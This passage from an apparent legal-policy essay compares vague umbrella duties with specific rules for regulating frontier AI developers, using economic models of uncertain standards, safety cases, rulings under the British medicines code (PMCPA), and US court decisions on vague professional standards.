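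Diver also argued that instructions to an agency's own staff can be less transparent than rules for the public, because the staff share training and work under supervision. This may explain how a phrase like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" could be workable for an internal safety group but nearly useless to an outsider. He argued too that provisions on punishment can be vaguer than provisions on liability, because fewer officials apply them and in far fewer cases. A severe-breach finding is partly a provision on punishment, so by Diver's reasoning its drafters can accept more vagueness than in the testing rule, although the stigma of the finding still makes examples worth including.

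However, "precision" combines how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of conduct with when that detail is decided, which Kaplow (2012) separates in *General Characteristics of Rules*. The age limit fits its aim badly because it considers only one fact. The tables are just as fixed in advance but fit better. An adjudicator could also apply "unreasonable risk" crudely, by looking only at the pilot's age. Critics who call an umbrella duty imprecise may therefore be objecting that its content is decided too late or that it is too crude. Advance guidance would address the timing, but only more careful decisions would address the crudeness. Diver himself called generalisations about the best level of precision "inherently suspect".

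### Whether principles can be more certain than rules

Kaplow and Diver both accept that rules usually make outcomes easier to predict. The criminologist John Braithwaite disputed this in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He agreed that rules give more certainty when conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but argued that principles give more certainty when conduct is complex and changing and involves large economic interests.

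His reasoning starts with how rules multiply over time. A company with good lawyers finds a gap in a rule, the regulator writes another rule to fill it, and the lawyers look for a gap between the two. Eventually there are so many provisions that the outcome depends on which ones an official happens to apply, so it can be unpredictable even if each rule is clear. For example, a rule that developers must test every new model before release leaves open whether an update is a new model and whether a limited preview is a release. A principle that no developer may expose the public to an unassessed dangerous capability applies equally in all these cases.

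Braithwaite thought a binding principle backed by non-binding rules would provide the most certainty, if regulators and companies regularly discussed what the principle required. A developer that followed the rules would normally be in compliance, but it could not use them to defend conduct that plainly defeated the principle. This arrangement closely resembles an umbrella duty above a set of specific rules, except that most industry codes make their specific rules binding too.

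Braithwaite's argument is weakest where it depends on regular discussion. If principles are predictable because experienced people have come to share an understanding of them, their wording contributes little to that predictability. AI developers have no common adjudicator and publish few reasons for their decisions, so they have had little chance to build such an understanding. A developer with billions at stake can also pay lawyers to contest what a principle means, just as it can pay them to find gaps in rules. The argument gives good reason to expect an umbrella duty to become clearer under an active adjudicator, but little reason to expect it to be clear when companies sign.

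Julia Black, a scholar of financial regulation, described further difficulties in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). A principle can be general yet precise to people who understand it the same way. It can improve communication between a regulator and a company or lead them to misunderstand each other. It gives companies flexibility, but companies unsure what it requires may be overcautious or copy one another. A principle needs enforcement to be credible, but if the regulator enforces it too aggressively, companies demand detailed rules and the principle falls out of use. Principles let a company's compliance staff design their own controls, but may also overload the staff. They can encourage people to think ethically or teach them to treat ethics as one more risk to manage. They can build trust between regulator and company, but they work well only if some trust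 already exists.

The paradox about enforcement is the most relevant to AI. If a new standards body expelled a leading developer in its first year for conduct that no published guidance had mentioned, it would probably lose its other members' support. But if it found no breaches in five years, nobody would take the duty seriously.

Black's pairs of opposite outcomes are useful warnings but weak predictions, because if principles can produce both cautious and careless companies, almost any result is consistent with the theory. Better predictions require identifying when each outcome is likely, which an economic model had already done for the paradox about compliance.

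### Why an uncertain duty can produce excess or neglect

Calfee and Craswell, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), asked how a profit-maximizing company behaves when it must act before it knows where a court will set the legal standard. They published another article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, in 1986. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway takes more risk if it runs more trains or spends less on devices that catch sparks.

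Let x be the amount of risk the railway imposes, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the chance that a court finds it liable. If a liable railway pays for all the harm, its expected profit is

B(x) − F(x)·L(x).

The best level of risk for society, x\*, is the one at which a little more risk adds equally to the railway's benefit and to other people's harm. At that level, a small increase in risk changes the railway's expected profit at the rate

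[1 − F(x\*)]·L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)·L(x\*),

where L′ is the rate at which harm rises with x and F′ is the rate at which the chance of liability rises. The railway will take too much risk if the result is positive and too little if it is negative.

The expression contains two opposing incentives. The term with 1 − F is the extra harm that the railway expects to escape paying for because a court may not find it liable, which encourages neglect. The term with F′ reflects the fact that a safer railway is less likely to be found liable and face a large bill, which encourages excessive caution. Calfee and Craswell showed that errors equally likely in either direction do not cancel out, so a court that is right on average can still cause too much care or too little.

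The result depends on the penalty. Suppose a liable railway pays only for the harm beyond what a lawful railway would have caused. A marginal breach then costs almost nothing, so the incentive to be excessively cautious disappears and only the incentive to neglect remains. Similarly, a severe-breach finding, which reserves the heaviest sanctions for the worst conduct, should make developers less afraid of marginal breaches and so less inclined to waste money avoiding them. But if the adjudicator misses many breaches, light penalties for ordinary ones will make neglect more attractive.

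### A developer's sums

An invented example with a fixed penalty shows both effects. A developer can spend 0, 10, 20 or 30 on safety, and 20 is the right amount for society. A breach finding costs it 50. Let e be the chance that anyone enforces the duty at all, and p(x) the chance that enforcement leads to a breach finding if the developer has spent x. (Here x is care, whereas in the railway model it was risk.) The developer chooses the x that minimises

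x + e·p(x)·50.

A clear rule requires the developer to spend 20, so p is 1 if it spends less and 0 otherwise. Under a vague duty, p is 0.9 if the developer spends nothing, 0.6 at 10, 0.3 at 20 and 0.05 at 30. If enforcement is certain, the total cost of spending 20 under the vague duty is 20 + 1 × 0.3 × 50 = 35. The table gives the total for every choice, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Safety spending | Rule, e = 1 | Vague duty, e = 1 | Rule, e = 0.5 | Vague duty, e = 0.5 | Rule, e = 0.2 | Vague duty, e = 0.2 |
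|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 25 | **22.5** | **10** | **9** |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | **20** | 35 | **20** | 27.5 | 20 | 23 |
| 30 | 30 | **32.5** | 30 | 31.25 | 30 | 30.5 |

If enforcement is certain, the developer spends exactly 20 under the rule and 30 under the vague duty. Under the vague duty, spending the extra 10 reduces the chance of a breach finding from 0.3 to 0.05, which saves the developer 12.5 in expected penalties, even though the extra care is worth less than 10 to society.

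If the duty is enforced only half the time, the same step saves 6.25 and each earlier step saves 7.5. Each step costs 10, so the developer spends nothing. The developer still complies with the rule at that enforcement rate, because spending 20 removes the whole expected penalty of 25. If the enforcement rate falls to 0.2, the expected penalty under the rule is only 10, and the developer ignores the rule as well.

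A larger penalty can offset weak enforcement, but under the vague duty it can also cause overspending. With enforcement at one half, doubling the penalty to 100 gives the same expected penalty as certain enforcement, so the developer under the vague duty goes from spending nothing to spending too much. A penalty of 75 would produce the right amount. In this example, the developer spends 20 under the vague duty only if the penalty multiplied by e is between about 33 and 40, while under the rule anything above 20 is enough. Calfee and Craswell similarly concluded that the traditional advice to multiply penalties to make up for the chance of escape holds only in special cases. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, later found that this advice generally fails to give the best deterrence under two of the penalty regimes he compared.

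Guidance may do more than a larger penalty. Suppose worked examples and published rulings clarify the vague duty, so that the chances of a breach finding become 0.95, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. If the chance of enforcement is one half, spending nothing has an expected cost of 23.75 and spending 20 has an expected cost of 22.5, so the developer spends 20. It makes the same choice if enforcement is certain. The duty is now more predictable around the level that matters, but it is still not a rule, because a developer that spends 20 faces some risk and one that spends nothing might escape a breach finding. If the chance of enforcement falls to 0.2, the developer spends nothing even under the clearer duty.

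The example measures safety by money, although a developer could spend 20 on tests that would never detect the danger. This favours the rule, because it assumes that the rule's author knew how much the developer should spend and on what. The example also gives the developer no other reason to be careful, such as fear of an accident, pressure from staff or its reputation with customers. It leaves out competitors, though a developer racing a rival may worry much more about delay than about the safety budget. People may not calculate this way, and Korobkin (2000) revisited the choice between rules and standards for that reason in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*.

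The model has two other omissions that matter for voluntary frameworks. In the example, the rule and the vague duty are equally likely to be enforced, but an authority that fears losing cases under the vague duty will bring fewer of them. That would make neglect more likely under the vague duty than the table shows. The model also assumes that the text is fixed, but a developer that dislikes its own framework can usually rewrite it.

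### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues try to choose the form of the law under these conditions by proposing that it start with principles and become more specific over time. They considered nine safety practices separately. Four concern the model itself: scaling up capabilities responsibly, evaluating and red-teaming models, preventing misuse, and controlling and auditing training data. Four concern information and security: sharing reports about models, protecting model weights, receiving reports of vulnerabilities, and labelling AI-generated material. The ninth is prioritizing research on AI's risks.

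For each practice, they asked how specific a requirement should be at most and who should specify it. The second answer determines whether the detail belongs in legislation, regulation or voluntary standards. For example, a legislature might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, a regulator might name the capabilities, and a standards body could write the test protocol and revise it when the science changes.

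The answers to these questions probably differ between practices. A rule on reporting vulnerabilities could already be quite specific, because a contact address and a deadline for replying don't depend on unsettled science. Responsible scaling depends on disputed judgments about which capabilities are dangerous, so a detailed statute on it could easily be wrong. Schuett and colleagues accepted that some requirements could be rules from the start and that the right level of detail may change.

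Their case for beginning with principles rests on seven assumptions. They assume that AI's risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have different incentives from the public, and that regulators lack expertise and information but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. They wrote that anyone who rejects some of these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

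An authority with as little expertise and access to information as the argument assumes will miss many breaches. In the example above, a vague duty with a one-in-two chance of enforcement produced no spending on safety. Broad principles would therefore apply when the authority was least able to enforce them. This makes it essential to include the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues attached to their proposal and the urgent work they recommended to build regulatory capacity. A government that adopted the principles but postponed the oversight might do worse than one that adopted a few crude rules.

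### Safety cases

A safety case can reduce this difficulty because it requires the developer to explain in advance why it believes it has met a general duty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk under stated conditions of use. Safety cases, which nuclear power and aviation already use, spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that companies could follow design rules without examining the safety of the whole system.

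A safety case has four components. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, and the scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those arguments. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the people who decide on deployment receive it. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

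Buhl and colleagues sketched an example in which an unacceptable risk is a probability of at least one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event. It breaks this claim into several dangerous capabilities and offers test results to show that the model lacks each one. The description of the scope includes an AI assistant that monitors users' activity and reports suspected misuse to a staff member.

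This gives an adjudicator much more specific guidance than a phrase like "high safety standards". In the earlier hypothetical, a developer ran a model internally for six months with monitoring switched off, and no specific rule covered this. If the developer's safety case had covered internal use and listed monitoring among its conditions, switching monitoring off would have broken a condition of the developer's own argument that the model was safe. The adjudicator could then have found a stand-alone breach without inventing a standard for monitoring. Buhl and colleagues also want the safety case to justify the developer's safety framework. A developer would have to explain why models below its chosen threshold are safe enough, rather than just report that its model was below that threshold.

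Critics of safety cases in other industries say that they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The critics' concern applies to the specimen's threshold of an annual risk below one in ten million, because no amount of testing could directly confirm a risk that low for an event that has never happened. A claim to meet the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the argument, and a developer with good writers might persuade a reviewer who has less time and less access to the model.

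### How the proposals have held up since 2024

As an example of a specific rule, Schuett and colleagues gave a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. In 2024 that might have looked sensible for a chatbot. Developers have since built agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and people's ratings of a chatbot's answers reveal little about what an agent will do partway through such a task. The broad principle that a system should be safe still covers agents, so the case for keeping technical detail out of statutes looks stronger than it did.

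Safety practices are more mature than they were, which should leave more room for specific rules. Four companies had published safety frameworks when Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, and twelve had by December 2025. The EU Code of 2025 already sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But the expected shift from principles to rules has not happened everywhere. The EU Code's performance indicators were dropped during drafting, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Rapid progress in AI makes detailed rules obsolete sooner, and a company writing its own framework can also cite that progress to avoid commitments it would find inconvenient. Experience alone may not produce more specific duties without a regulator to press for them.

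Safety cases adapt to new technology more easily than fixed rules because the developer can change its methods for each system. But the specimen's argument, that a model cannot cause a catastrophe because it lacks the ability, becomes harder to sustain as models improve. A developer must then show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities. Buhl and colleagues said that nobody yet knew how to show reliably that such models are safe. A safety case therefore shows most clearly what an umbrella duty requires for weaker models, where the duty matters less.

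Progress also shortens the useful life of each safety case. The specimen allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and for some additional training. The developer has to prepare a new case once the model passes those limits. A code could make this a specific rule under the umbrella duty, barring developers from relying on a safety case once the model has passed the limits stated in it. An adjudicator could check the additional training against the developer's records without deciding whether the original argument was right.

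## Decided cases under the British medicines code

Braithwaite and Black expected a broad principle to become predictable only where somebody applies it regularly. British drug companies have worked under such an arrangement for decades. Their trade association, the ABPI, agreed its first code in 1958, and in 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to run the code independently. The PMCPA publishes reasoned reports on its cases, so outsiders can see how it has interpreted the code's broadest duties.

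The code covers how companies promote prescription medicines and how they deal with doctors, patients and the public. A government body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), decides whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. Most disputes under the code are therefore about what a company said or paid for, and much of the evidence is written.

### Three kinds of clause

Clause 5.1 is the umbrella duty: "Companies must maintain high standards at all times." The ABPI's guidance on it is thin. It advises companies to have policies that communicate their standards and to train their staff. Compliance with the code's specific rules is much easier to check. A company must not promote a medicine before it has a licence, advertise a prescription-only medicine to the public, or call a product "new" once it has been generally available for more than a year.

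Under Clause 2, which provides the severe-breach finding, a company's conduct "must never be such as to bring discredit upon, or reduce confidence in" the industry. Taken alone, that wording is at least as vague as "high standards", and it seems to protect the industry's image more than patients. The guidance narrows it by describing a breach ruling as "a sign of particular censure" and listing conduct likely to deserve one, such as prejudicing patient safety, offering inducements to prescribe, promoting an unlicensed medicine, or breaking a promise to stop by doing too little after an earlier ruling. Several similar and serious breaches in one therapeutic area within a short period can also qualify.

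The drafters also tried to give companies fair notice. The 2024 edition came into force that October, but the PMCPA could not find a company in breach of a newly introduced requirement before the end of the year.

### From complaint to sanction

Doctors, employees, competitors and members of the public can complain, anonymously if they wish. The PMCPA also treats critical press reports and companies' own admissions as complaints. Individuals pay nothing. Before complaining about a rival, a drug company must offer to settle the matter in talks between senior staff, and it pays a charge for any allegation it loses.

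One PMCPA official prepares the case and others decide it. The accused company has fifteen working days to respond. A Panel of as few as two members then rules without a hearing, using only the papers. The complainant has to prove that a breach is more likely than not, which is the "balance of probabilities" standard. The PMCPA can ask third parties for evidence, but it is not an investigatory body and relies mainly on what the two sides submit.

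Either side can appeal the ruling to the Appeal Board, where both may appear in person. The Board has seats for nine independent members, including a legally qualified chair, doctors, pharmacists and a patient representative, and for eight people from the industry. Independent members must be in the majority whenever the Board considers a case.

A company that accepts a breach ruling has five working days to sign an undertaking that it has stopped the practice and will take all possible steps to avoid a similar breach. It also pays an administrative charge that depends on how many matters it lost, is higher if the company appeals and fails, and is halved if it reported itself. The PMCPA then publishes a report that names the company and the medicine. After a Clause 2 finding, the PMCPA also places advertisements about the case in the medical, pharmaceutical and nursing press, and the company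 has to contribute to the cost.

The Appeal Board can add heavier sanctions. It can order an audit of the company's procedures, require the company to submit future promotional material for vetting, make it issue a correction, or reprimand it publicly. It can also recommend that the ABPI's board suspend or expel the company. The ABPI board must ratify the recommendation unless the Appeal Board made an error or the penalty is manifestly disproportionate, so it has little discretion to protect a fellow member.

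More than sixty companies outside the association have agreed to follow the code. If somebody complains about a company that has not agreed, the PMCPA invites it to accept the code for that case. If the company refuses, the PMCPA tells the complainant to go to the MHRA. If an outside company that had agreed stops cooperating and withdraws, the Appeal Board can remove it from the list of companies that follow the code and tell the MHRA that the PMCPA is no longer responsible for it. A company can therefore leave the code, but doing so draws the attention of a regulator with statutory powers.

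### A breach of high standards alone

In November 2024 an anonymous guest complained about a diabetes awards evening at Sanofi's UK head office. The guest suspected that Sanofi, the sole sponsor, had steered prizes towards work on type 1 diabetes to prepare for the launch of teplizumab, which was not yet licensed in the UK. According to PMCPA's *CASE/0363/11/24 Complainant v Sanofi* (2026), the Panel found no evidence for this. Sanofi supplied only three of the 31 judges, who sat in separate groups and could see each other's scores. The Panel also found no evidence that the evening promoted teplizumab, so it rejected the allegation of disguised promotion, the only allegation in the case made under a specific rule.

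It still found a breach of Clause 5.1, because guests might not have realised how much influence Sanofi had. The sponsorship contract made Sanofi the exclusive sponsor and let it help shape the programme. The organisers agreed the guest list with Sanofi in advance, and 23 Sanofi staff attended.

Sanofi objected that the complainant had never raised transparency and that the PMCPA had not asked about it. It also pointed out that the evening was held in its own building, and that the booklet on every seat had "Sponsored by Sanofi" on the cover and identified the judges who worked for Sanofi. The Appeal Board upheld the ruling in January 2026. It considered transparency inseparable from the original complaint, and held that guests could know Sanofi was involved without knowing the extent of its involvement. For example, it said, they might not have known that Sanofi held a quarter of the seats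 on the steering committee, or what share of the judges it employed.

This was a fully stand-alone breach, so an adjudicator can evidently apply "high standards" without finding that another rule was broken. It is more doubtful whether Sanofi had fair notice. A careful company would have known that another clause required sponsored material to indicate the sponsor's role clearly, but it might not have guessed that naming its judges in the booklet was insufficient. The Appeal Board's reasons don't explain why it was. The next sponsor can read the decision and disclose more, which is the benefit Kaplow attributed to published rulings.

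### How a breach becomes serious

A case that the PMCPA completed in June 2026 went through all the other layers before reaching Clause 2. AGB Pharma sold Adaflex, a melatonin product for insomnia in children and adolescents with ADHD. Its prescribing information, the short summary that must accompany promotional material, covered pregnancy and breastfeeding but omitted a caution in the full product document that high doses and prolonged use might compromise fertility.

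AGB replied that the risk was theoretical, that the code did not list fertility among the required contents, and that it had voluntarily added the caution in April 2025, months before the complaint. According to PMCPA's *CASE/0719/09/25 Complainant v AGB Pharma*, the Panel first ruled that mentioning pregnancy but not fertility could mislead readers into thinking there was no fertility concern. It then found that the summary lacked a relevant precaution, which broke a second specific rule. It also ruled that AGB had failed to maintain high standards, because prescribing information contributes to patient safety. Finally, it found a breach of Clause 2, citing the example about patient safety and the roughly sixteen months the summary had been in use.

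The Panel's reasoning is clear, but it relied little on Clause 5.1. The Panel identified no patient harmed by the omission, so it read "prejudicing patient safety" to include possible as well as actual effects on safety. That reading may be sensible for medicines, but it lowers the threshold for a finding that is supposed to be exceptional.

A broken undertaking is a firmer basis for finding a breach of Clause 2. Pharmafile's *PMCPA* (October 2013) reported on a complaint by Novo Nordisk about a press release for Sanofi's drug Lyxumia. The PMCPA ruled that the press release breached an undertaking Sanofi had given in an earlier case, and that Sanofi had therefore breached Clause 2. Sanofi would have found it much harder to argue that its duty was vague than under "high standards", because it had already received a ruling and promised in writing to avoid a similar breach. An undertaking in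 effect turns a decision under a broad duty into a specific rule for one company. If Sanofi hid the extent of its role at another awards evening, the PMCPA could rely on the undertaking instead of arguing about high standards again.

Sanofi's most recent Clause 2 rulings concerned Beyfortus, its product against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and Pfizer's competing vaccine. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi sanctioned by PMCPA over CEO's 'bold claims' about Pfizer RSV vaccine* reports that the Panel objected to "very bold and unequivocal claims" by Sanofi's chief executive in an interview. He had suggested that the UK put price before efficacy when it chose Pfizer's vaccine. The Panel thought this might undermine the vaccination programme while uptake was already falling. Sanofi argued that its preparations for the interview and its prompt corrections showed that it had not discredited the industry,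 but the PMCPA disagreed.

In July 2026 the PMCPA announced two more Clause 2 findings over Beyfortus (PMCPA, *Cases ruled in breach of Clause 2*, 2026). The first case concerned a press release, and the second concerned two articles and two social media posts by employees. In the second case, the Panel had referred Sanofi to the Appeal Board to consider further sanctions (PMCPA, *Interim Case Report*). The Board publicly reprimanded the company but decided against a PMCPA audit at that stage. Sanofi's representatives, nearly all of whom had started their roles after the complaints, had told the Board that new leaders were changing the company's culture and that a third party was about to audit its procedures (PMCPA, *Public reprimand for Sanofi*). The Board asked to see the third party's audit report in October 2026 and deferred its decision on further sanctions until then.

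AGB had corrected its summary before the complaint, and Sanofi had promptly corrected its chief executive's claims, yet both received a Clause 2 finding. Self-reporting does not guarantee a milder ruling either. PMCPA's *CASE/0284/09/24 Voluntary admission by Sanofi* concerns tickets for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, which Sanofi gave to patients through a patient organisation. Sanofi reported itself, and the PMCPA still found breaches of Clause 2, the rule on gifts and the duty to maintain high standards. This approach bases the finding on the conduct, but a company that expects the heaviest censure anyway has less reason to report itself.

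### Breaches that stopped short of Clause 2

The number of broken rules does not decide whether a breach is serious. AGB had breached only two specific rules. In February 2026 the PMCPA completed a case against Cipla, based on complaints from an individual and a competitor, Lupin Healthcare. PMCPA's *Clause 5*, which lists recent cases by clause, shows that Cipla breached eleven provisions, including those on disguised promotion and misleading claims, but the PMCPA found no breach of Clause 2.

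The same list has two Moderna cases from 2025. In one, which Moderna reported, the PMCPA found breaches of Clause 5.1, the duty to maintain high standards, and of rules on donations and on certifying non-promotional material. In the other, which began with an individual's complaint, it found breaches of Clause 5.1 and three specific provisions, including the ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public. Neither case includes a ruling on Clause 2, which is reserved for special censure.

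An older case shows that a company can breach one of the two broad duties without breaching the other. A consultant physician complained about the arrangements for a Sanofi meeting. The PMCPA called the impression Sanofi had given "unacceptable" and found a breach of the high-standards duty, then numbered 9.1, but Pharmafile reported that the PMCPA did not consider the conduct bad enough to breach Clause 2.

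### A count of recent cases

The PMCPA's list makes a rough count possible. It has 78 entries under Clause 5.1, one of them an interim report and the rest completed between April 2025 and June 2026. Sorted by outcome, they look like this:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Clause 5.1 breached, no other breach | 1 |
| Clause 5.1 and specific rules breached, Clause 2 not breached | 30 |
| Clause 5.1, specific rules and Clause 2 all breached | 6 |
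| Specific rules breached, Clause 5.1 not breached | 20 |
| No breach | 21 |

The only stand-alone breach was in the Sanofi awards case. The other 36 breaches of Clause 5.1 accompanied breaches of specific rules. Most of them were probably follow-on breaches, although the list doesn't give reasons and some may have rested on separate facts. The code is more than sixty years old, and the PMCPA still rarely applies the umbrella duty alone.

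The PMCPA also does not find a breach of the umbrella duty, Clause 5.1, every time it finds a specific breach. It found at least one specific breach in 56 entries and a breach of Clause 5.1 as well in 36 of them, or 64%. Thirteen of the twenty exceptions fall into two groups. In seven cases, all begun by a health professional's complaint received on the same day, the companies broke the same two rules on disguised promotion. In the other six, they broke only provision 10.10, in the clause on events and hospitality. The PMCPA cleared the company of breaching Clause 5.1 in all thirteen, which is modest evidence that it treats similar cases consistently.

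Clause 2 was at issue in 46 entries, and the PMCPA found it breached in six, or 13%. The examples in the guidance predicted these findings poorly. Promoting an unlicensed medicine is on the list of conduct "likely" to breach Clause 2, but in the seven entries where the PMCPA found a breach of the rule against it, it declined to find a breach of Clause 2. It may have had good reasons in each case, but a company that relied on the guidance would have overestimated its risk. AGB, on the other hand, might well have underestimated its risk.

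These figures cover only cases in which somebody raised Clause 5.1, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it would apply across all complaints. The PMCPA presents the list as its most recent cases, so it may be incomplete, and some entries combine two complaints. The entries are also not independent. For example, Pfizer's complaints against Sanofi account for three of the six Clause 2 findings.

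### Whether the sanctions are strong enough

In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden* (2015), Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari analysed the rules of the two countries' self-regulatory bodies and their complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012. The British body found breaches in 597 cases and the Swedish one in 536, more than one a week in each country. About a sixth of the British cases counted as particularly serious.

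Their main criticism was that breaking the code cost companies very little. In Britain, the charges averaged about €765,000 a year for the whole industry, or roughly 0.005% of its sales. They also found that active monitoring by the self-regulator produced 47% of complaints in Sweden, but only two complaints in Britain over nine years. They suggested larger fines, more active monitoring and vetting of material before companies use it.

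Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016) studied the PMCPA's rulings on off-label promotion, which is marketing a medicine for a use its licence does not cover. They read the case reports from 2003 to 2012 and found breaches in 74 cases, involving 43 companies and 65 drugs. Nineteen of the companies breached the rules more than once. The typical complaint came from a competitor or health professional and concerned printed claims, so the researchers doubted that the system could detect campaigns a company coordinated internally.

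The ABPI's own account is more favourable. In the introduction to the code, it describes a complaint as a serious matter for the company and the whole industry, and says that companies devote considerable resources to compliance. The PMCPA's *2025 Annual Report* also notes that 98% of Panel rulings on complaints received in 2024 stood, either because the parties accepted them or because the Appeal Board upheld them. That is a good sign for consistency, but a weaker one than it looks, because companies that lose an appeal pay the higher charge and anonymous complainants who leave no contact details cannot appeal. The figure also does not measure deterrence.

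The most severe sanctions matter more for deterrence than the charges. In March 2023 the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk for two years after the company paid for weight-management training for health professionals that the Appeal Board regarded as large-scale disguised promotion of its drug Saxenda. The suspension was humiliating, but the company could still sell medicines in Britain and launched Wegovy there that September. It also remained subject to the PMCPA's complaints process, which cleared it over a complaint from November 2024, during the suspension.

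In the invented example of a developer's safety spending, a penalty worked only if it was large compared with the cost of taking care. Charges of 0.005% of sales are too small for any safeguard with a significant cost, so the medicines code has to rely on embarrassment and on how seriously managers take a ruling. In the recent list, AstraZeneca, Organon and Sanofi account for 16 of the 37 breaches of Clause 5.1, with AstraZeneca involved in eight. These repeated breaches make it hard to argue that one public finding is usually enough to prevent more. They do not prove that the code fails, because large companies produce more material and attract more complaints, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it.

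### What an AI code could copy

Several parts of this system would suit AI developers and be easy to adopt. An AI code could require an undertaking after every breach, publish the reasons for each ruling, and list examples of severe breaches. If an adjudicator ruled that running a dangerous model without monitoring fell below high standards, the developer would promise in writing not to do it again, and breaking that promise could count as a severe breach. The guidance on Clause 5.2 makes companies responsible for what their staff do within the scope of the code, even when they act against instructions. An AI code could apply the same principle to a developer's AI agents.

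The code's rules on evidence would work poorly for AI companies. A doctor who distrusts an advertisement can send the PMCPA a copy, but the most dangerous conduct at an AI company may leave no trace visible to outsiders. If complainants had to prove their case and the adjudicator could not investigate, a developer could defeat most complaints about internal use by withholding its records. An adjudicator for AI companies would need access to logs and staff, or a rule requiring the developer to show that it met the duty, as in a safety case. Allowing anonymous complaints would help, since employees are often the only people who know what happened.

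The PMCPA also built its body of decisions from many small, comparable disputes. A handful of frontier developers will produce far fewer, so an adjudicator may face its first important case with no close precedent. Drafters could partly compensate by publishing rulings on hypothetical cases before real ones arise.

Rivals are useful complainants because they know the science and have a reason to look for breaches. Drug companies were named complainants in only five of the 78 entries, but the PMCPA found a breach of Clause 5.1 in all five and of Clause 2 in three. Companies pay a charge if they lose, which probably discourages weak complaints. AI developers can test one another's released models and challenge false claims about them, but they cannot see how a rival uses a model internally. With so few signatories, they may also tacitly agree not to complain about one another. It would also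 be hard to fill industry seats on an appeal board with people who have no stake in the case.

The MHRA's role would be the hardest part of the British system to reproduce for AI. British law bans some of the same conduct as the code, such as advertising prescription medicines to the public, and the association consults the MHRA on the code and on appointments to the Appeal Board. An AI developer that left a private code would face only the duties the law already imposed on it, which vary widely between countries.

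An AI code would also have to decide cases much faster. The AGB case took almost ten months and the Sanofi awards case almost fourteen, by which time an AI developer might have replaced the model in dispute. The medicines code has a quicker route for urgent cases. If the MHRA complains about the safety or proper use of a medicine and asks for an advertisement to be withdrawn, the company has five working days to respond. If the Panel upholds the complaint, the company must suspend the advertisement immediately, even if it intends to appeal.

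## Court rulings on whether broad duties are too vague

A drug company that accepts the British medicines code lets the PMCPA decide what "high standards" means. When a broad duty has the force of law, anyone accused of breaking it can also ask a court to rule that it was too vague to apply. An investment banker, a theme park and a hotel chain all made this argument and lost. A medical laboratory won, but on the narrower ground that the order it had received was too unclear to obey.

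In the United States, challenges to vague laws usually rest on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A law must give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to know what it forbids, and it must give officials a standard to apply. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. They also judge the law by what the accused did, so a developer that ran a dangerous model with no monitoring couldn't escape liability because it was unclear whether monitoring 95% of the model's actions would have been enough.

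The constitutional guarantee limits governments, so it would not directly protect the members of a purely private code. The code's adjudicator would still have to explain how a company could have known what the duty required, and courts have found several ways to do that.

### Professional custom

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that some AI companies want to copy, has an umbrella duty much like the British one. Its Rule 2010 requires members to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". The New York Stock Exchange had a similar rule that punished conduct inconsistent with those principles, and neither rule lists what it forbids.

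In *Heath v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2009), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered whether such a rule gives fair notice. Thomas Heath was a J.P. Morgan banker who advised Hibernia Bank on its sale to Capital One for about $5.3 billion. In early 2005 he agreed to join Bank of America once he had finished the deal. During a phone call on 1 March, a future colleague asked him about rumours of a transaction. Heath made him promise secrecy, then named the buyer and said how much of the price it would pay in cash. The colleague told somebody else at Bank of America, who phoned Capital One to ask for a role. The merger went ahead on the same terms five days later, but J.P. Morgan fired Heath and Bank of America withdrew its offer.

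The exchange charged Heath only under its broad rule, and its enforcement staff told the hearing panel that no relevant precedent existed. The panel accepted that he had a momentary lapse of judgment and had not acted in bad faith, but it censured him and fined him $100,000. Heath appealed to the SEC and then to the court. He argued that the rule required bad faith and that, if it did not, he could not have known that an honest mistake would break it.

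Heath lost both arguments. The court held that he had fair notice, because any reasonably prudent securities professional would recognise that disclosing a client's secrets in these circumstances was unethical. He could have learned the standard from his profession, even though the exchange had never written it down. He had also read J.P. Morgan's code of conduct, which prohibited such disclosures.

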